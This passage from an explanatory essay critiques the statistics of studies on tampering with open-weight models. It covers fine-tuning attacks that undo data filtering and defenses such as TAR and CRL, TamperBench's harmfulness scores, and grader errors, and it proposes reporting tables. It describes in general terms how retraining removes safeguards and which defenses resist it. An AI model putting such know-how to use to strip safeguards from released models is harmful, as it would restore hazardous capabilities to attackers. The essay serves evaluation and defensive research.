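The design is also unbalanced, because Rosati and colleagues sped up retraining for the filtered model but only slowed it for the unfiltered one. They argue that a guarantee has to hold for the version of a model that an attacker can retrain fastest. By that standard, the fair comparison is between the fastest-retraining versions of the two models. If they had sped up the unfiltered model as well, it might again have retrained faster than the filtered one.

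The attack also differs from the original ones in that it lasted 293 steps instead of up to 10,000 and trained on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark instead of biology text. It also used plain gradient descent, and the paper notes that other training methods need their own analysis. The paper limits its experimental conclusion to these runs and this training budget, and says that filtering can still be useful.

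Their mathematical argument is better supported. They prove that the absence of information in a released model can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. In their simplest example, the right answer equals the input, but the model multiplies the input by a weight of zero, so its output contains no information about the answer. One training step can set the weight to one and make every answer correct.

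The experiment also provides the spread between attack runs that differ only in their seed, which hazard studies rarely publish. Corrected for the small number of runs, the standard deviations of the held-out scores are between about 3 and 7 points, a range that includes the 4 points assumed in the budget calculations. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and some of this spread is specific to the 100 questions and would shrink on a larger set.

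### Many attack settings, no repeated runs

TAMPERBENCH, which Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026, covers far more models and attacks than the studies above, but it measures something different. Its main metric, the StrongREJECT score, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether a model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its response is. The language model GPT-4o-mini grades the responses. The score doesn't measure whether a response is correct, and the study leaves out defenses that work by keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model.

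Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, but they don't report repeated seeds for the winning settings, intervals for the scores, or the number of prompts. With 100 to 300 prompts, the detectable difference between two tampered models would be about 5 to 8 points. This estimate doesn't account for variation between runs or the upward bias from picking the highest score.

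That is precise enough to support the main finding, that tampering badly compromised all 21 models. Under its worst attack, each model scored above 0.74, far above its score before tampering. Even if luck in the search for the worst attack had inflated every score by 0.10, the finding would still hold.

The finer rankings are less certain. The strongest kind of attack averaged 0.84, and two others averaged 0.82 and 0.81. Its highest score on 14 of the 21 models is better evidence that it ranks first, although many of these models are closely related. Another attack, which changes a model's internal processing without retraining it, was run with only one setting because each run took a lot of resources. It scored relatively low on the larger models, but the other attacks had 40 tries each.

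Hossain and colleagues also compared models before and after their developers' post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The post-trained versions were less harmful after tampering in all four sizes of Qwen3 and more harmful in all three sizes of Llama 3. If both directions were equally likely for each model, four matching results would have a two-sided p-value of 0.125 and three would have 0.25. Hossain and colleagues present the pattern as a possibility, which seems about right.

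#### Results that change with the grader

Whether one defense appears to have an effect depends on the grader. The defended model, CRL, and its undefended counterpart both averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks when graded by GPT-4o-mini. With a smaller grading model, CRL averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, a 6-point difference. The smaller grader was trained on scores produced with the same rubric, so the two graders don't provide independent evidence even when they agree.

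The general knowledge test had a grading problem that affected TAR, one of the defended models, much more than the others. A simple program looked for the letter of the chosen answer, but TAR left out the letter in 22% of its responses, while the undefended model always included it. When a language model graded TAR's responses instead, its score rose from 18% to 24%. The two grading methods agreed 98.4% of the time for the other models, so a validation on those models alone would have missed the problem.

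Hossain and colleagues found the error because they looked into an unusually low score. The corrected score was still far below the undefended model's roughly 45%, so the conclusion that TAR damages general ability did not change.

Repeating the winning attacks would improve the comparison with little extra work. The main search took 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 trials, not counting the attack with a single setting. Running each winning setting three more times with new seeds would add 504 trials, or 7.5%. Averaging the new runs alone would remove the excess due to lucky training runs, and their spread would show how much each attack depends on the seed. Removing the excess due to lucky prompts would require new prompts.

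### How rarely developers report these tests

All of this evidence comes from a few studies. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models don't cover tampering at all.

The existing studies may also overstate how well defenses resist tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, the best results hold for only several hundred steps. Sampling error alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent gap. More plausibly, developers stop once their own attacks fail, while outsiders keep trying new ones.

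Casper and O'Brien also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, so they aren't neutral about which defenses look promising. They acknowledge that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A large, statistically significant increase in the number of steps an attack needs can therefore be a small obstacle in practice.

### What a report can publish without revealing its questions

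Most of the missing inputs could be public without disclosing a single question. The most useful is a table of agreement between two models. Suppose tampered gpt-oss and one rival had these results on the 52 questions of TroubleshootingBench (all the counts are invented):

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss right | 8 | 12 |
| gpt-oss wrong | 3 | 29 |

The total scores alone, 20 against 11, give a lead of 17 points with a p-value of about 0.054. The four paired counts also allow McNemar's test, which gives a mid-p value of 0.021, and the Bonett-Price interval, which runs from about 2 to 31 points. Publishing these counts does not disclose the content of the questions.

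A report on more than two tampered models could publish a grid with one row per anonymous item and one column per model. With ten models, readers could compare all 45 pairs. They could also find the floor and ceiling items and check the effect of leaving out any one run.

A grid that labels each item by subject could show an attacker which subjects a defense covers worst, so the labels should be broad or absent. Shuffling the item numbers would also prevent someone who later obtains some of the questions from matching them to results. But a report should still mark which items belong together, such as those about the same protocol, because readers need this to calculate the design effect.

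The other figures fit in a short table. The example below uses the invented five-run design from the section on expert time:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Items and groups of related items | 60 items, all unrelated |
| Answers per item and run, and gradings per answer | 1 and 1 |
| Attack runs per defense | 5, differing only in their seed |
| Attacks and settings tried before choosing one | 40, chosen on a public question set |
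| Variance components, with the pilot's size | Items 0.06, attack runs 0.0016, answers 0.12, gradings 0.05 |
| Grader's results against expert labels, for each defense | Passed 27 of 30 correct answers and 3 of 60 incorrect ones |
| Interval method, and what it resamples | Mean difference with a t multiplier; no resampling |
| Detectable difference | 15 points |

Grader errors should appear as counts, because "95% specificity" could come from 19 of 20 answers or from 190 of 200.

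Rosati and colleagues would also report the scaling of the released weights, which parts of the model the attack could change, the training method and the tuning effort. These details describe the attack rather than the questions, so a developer might prefer to share some of them only with trusted testers. The total number of attempts and the amount of computing are safer to publish, and readers can use them to check whether both defenses were attacked with equal effort.

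Any claim that two models performed alike should include the smallest difference the test could detect. For example, if the long-form set in the gpt-oss study had 100 questions, the study could have reported "no significant difference, in a test able to detect differences of about 8 points" instead of "within noise."
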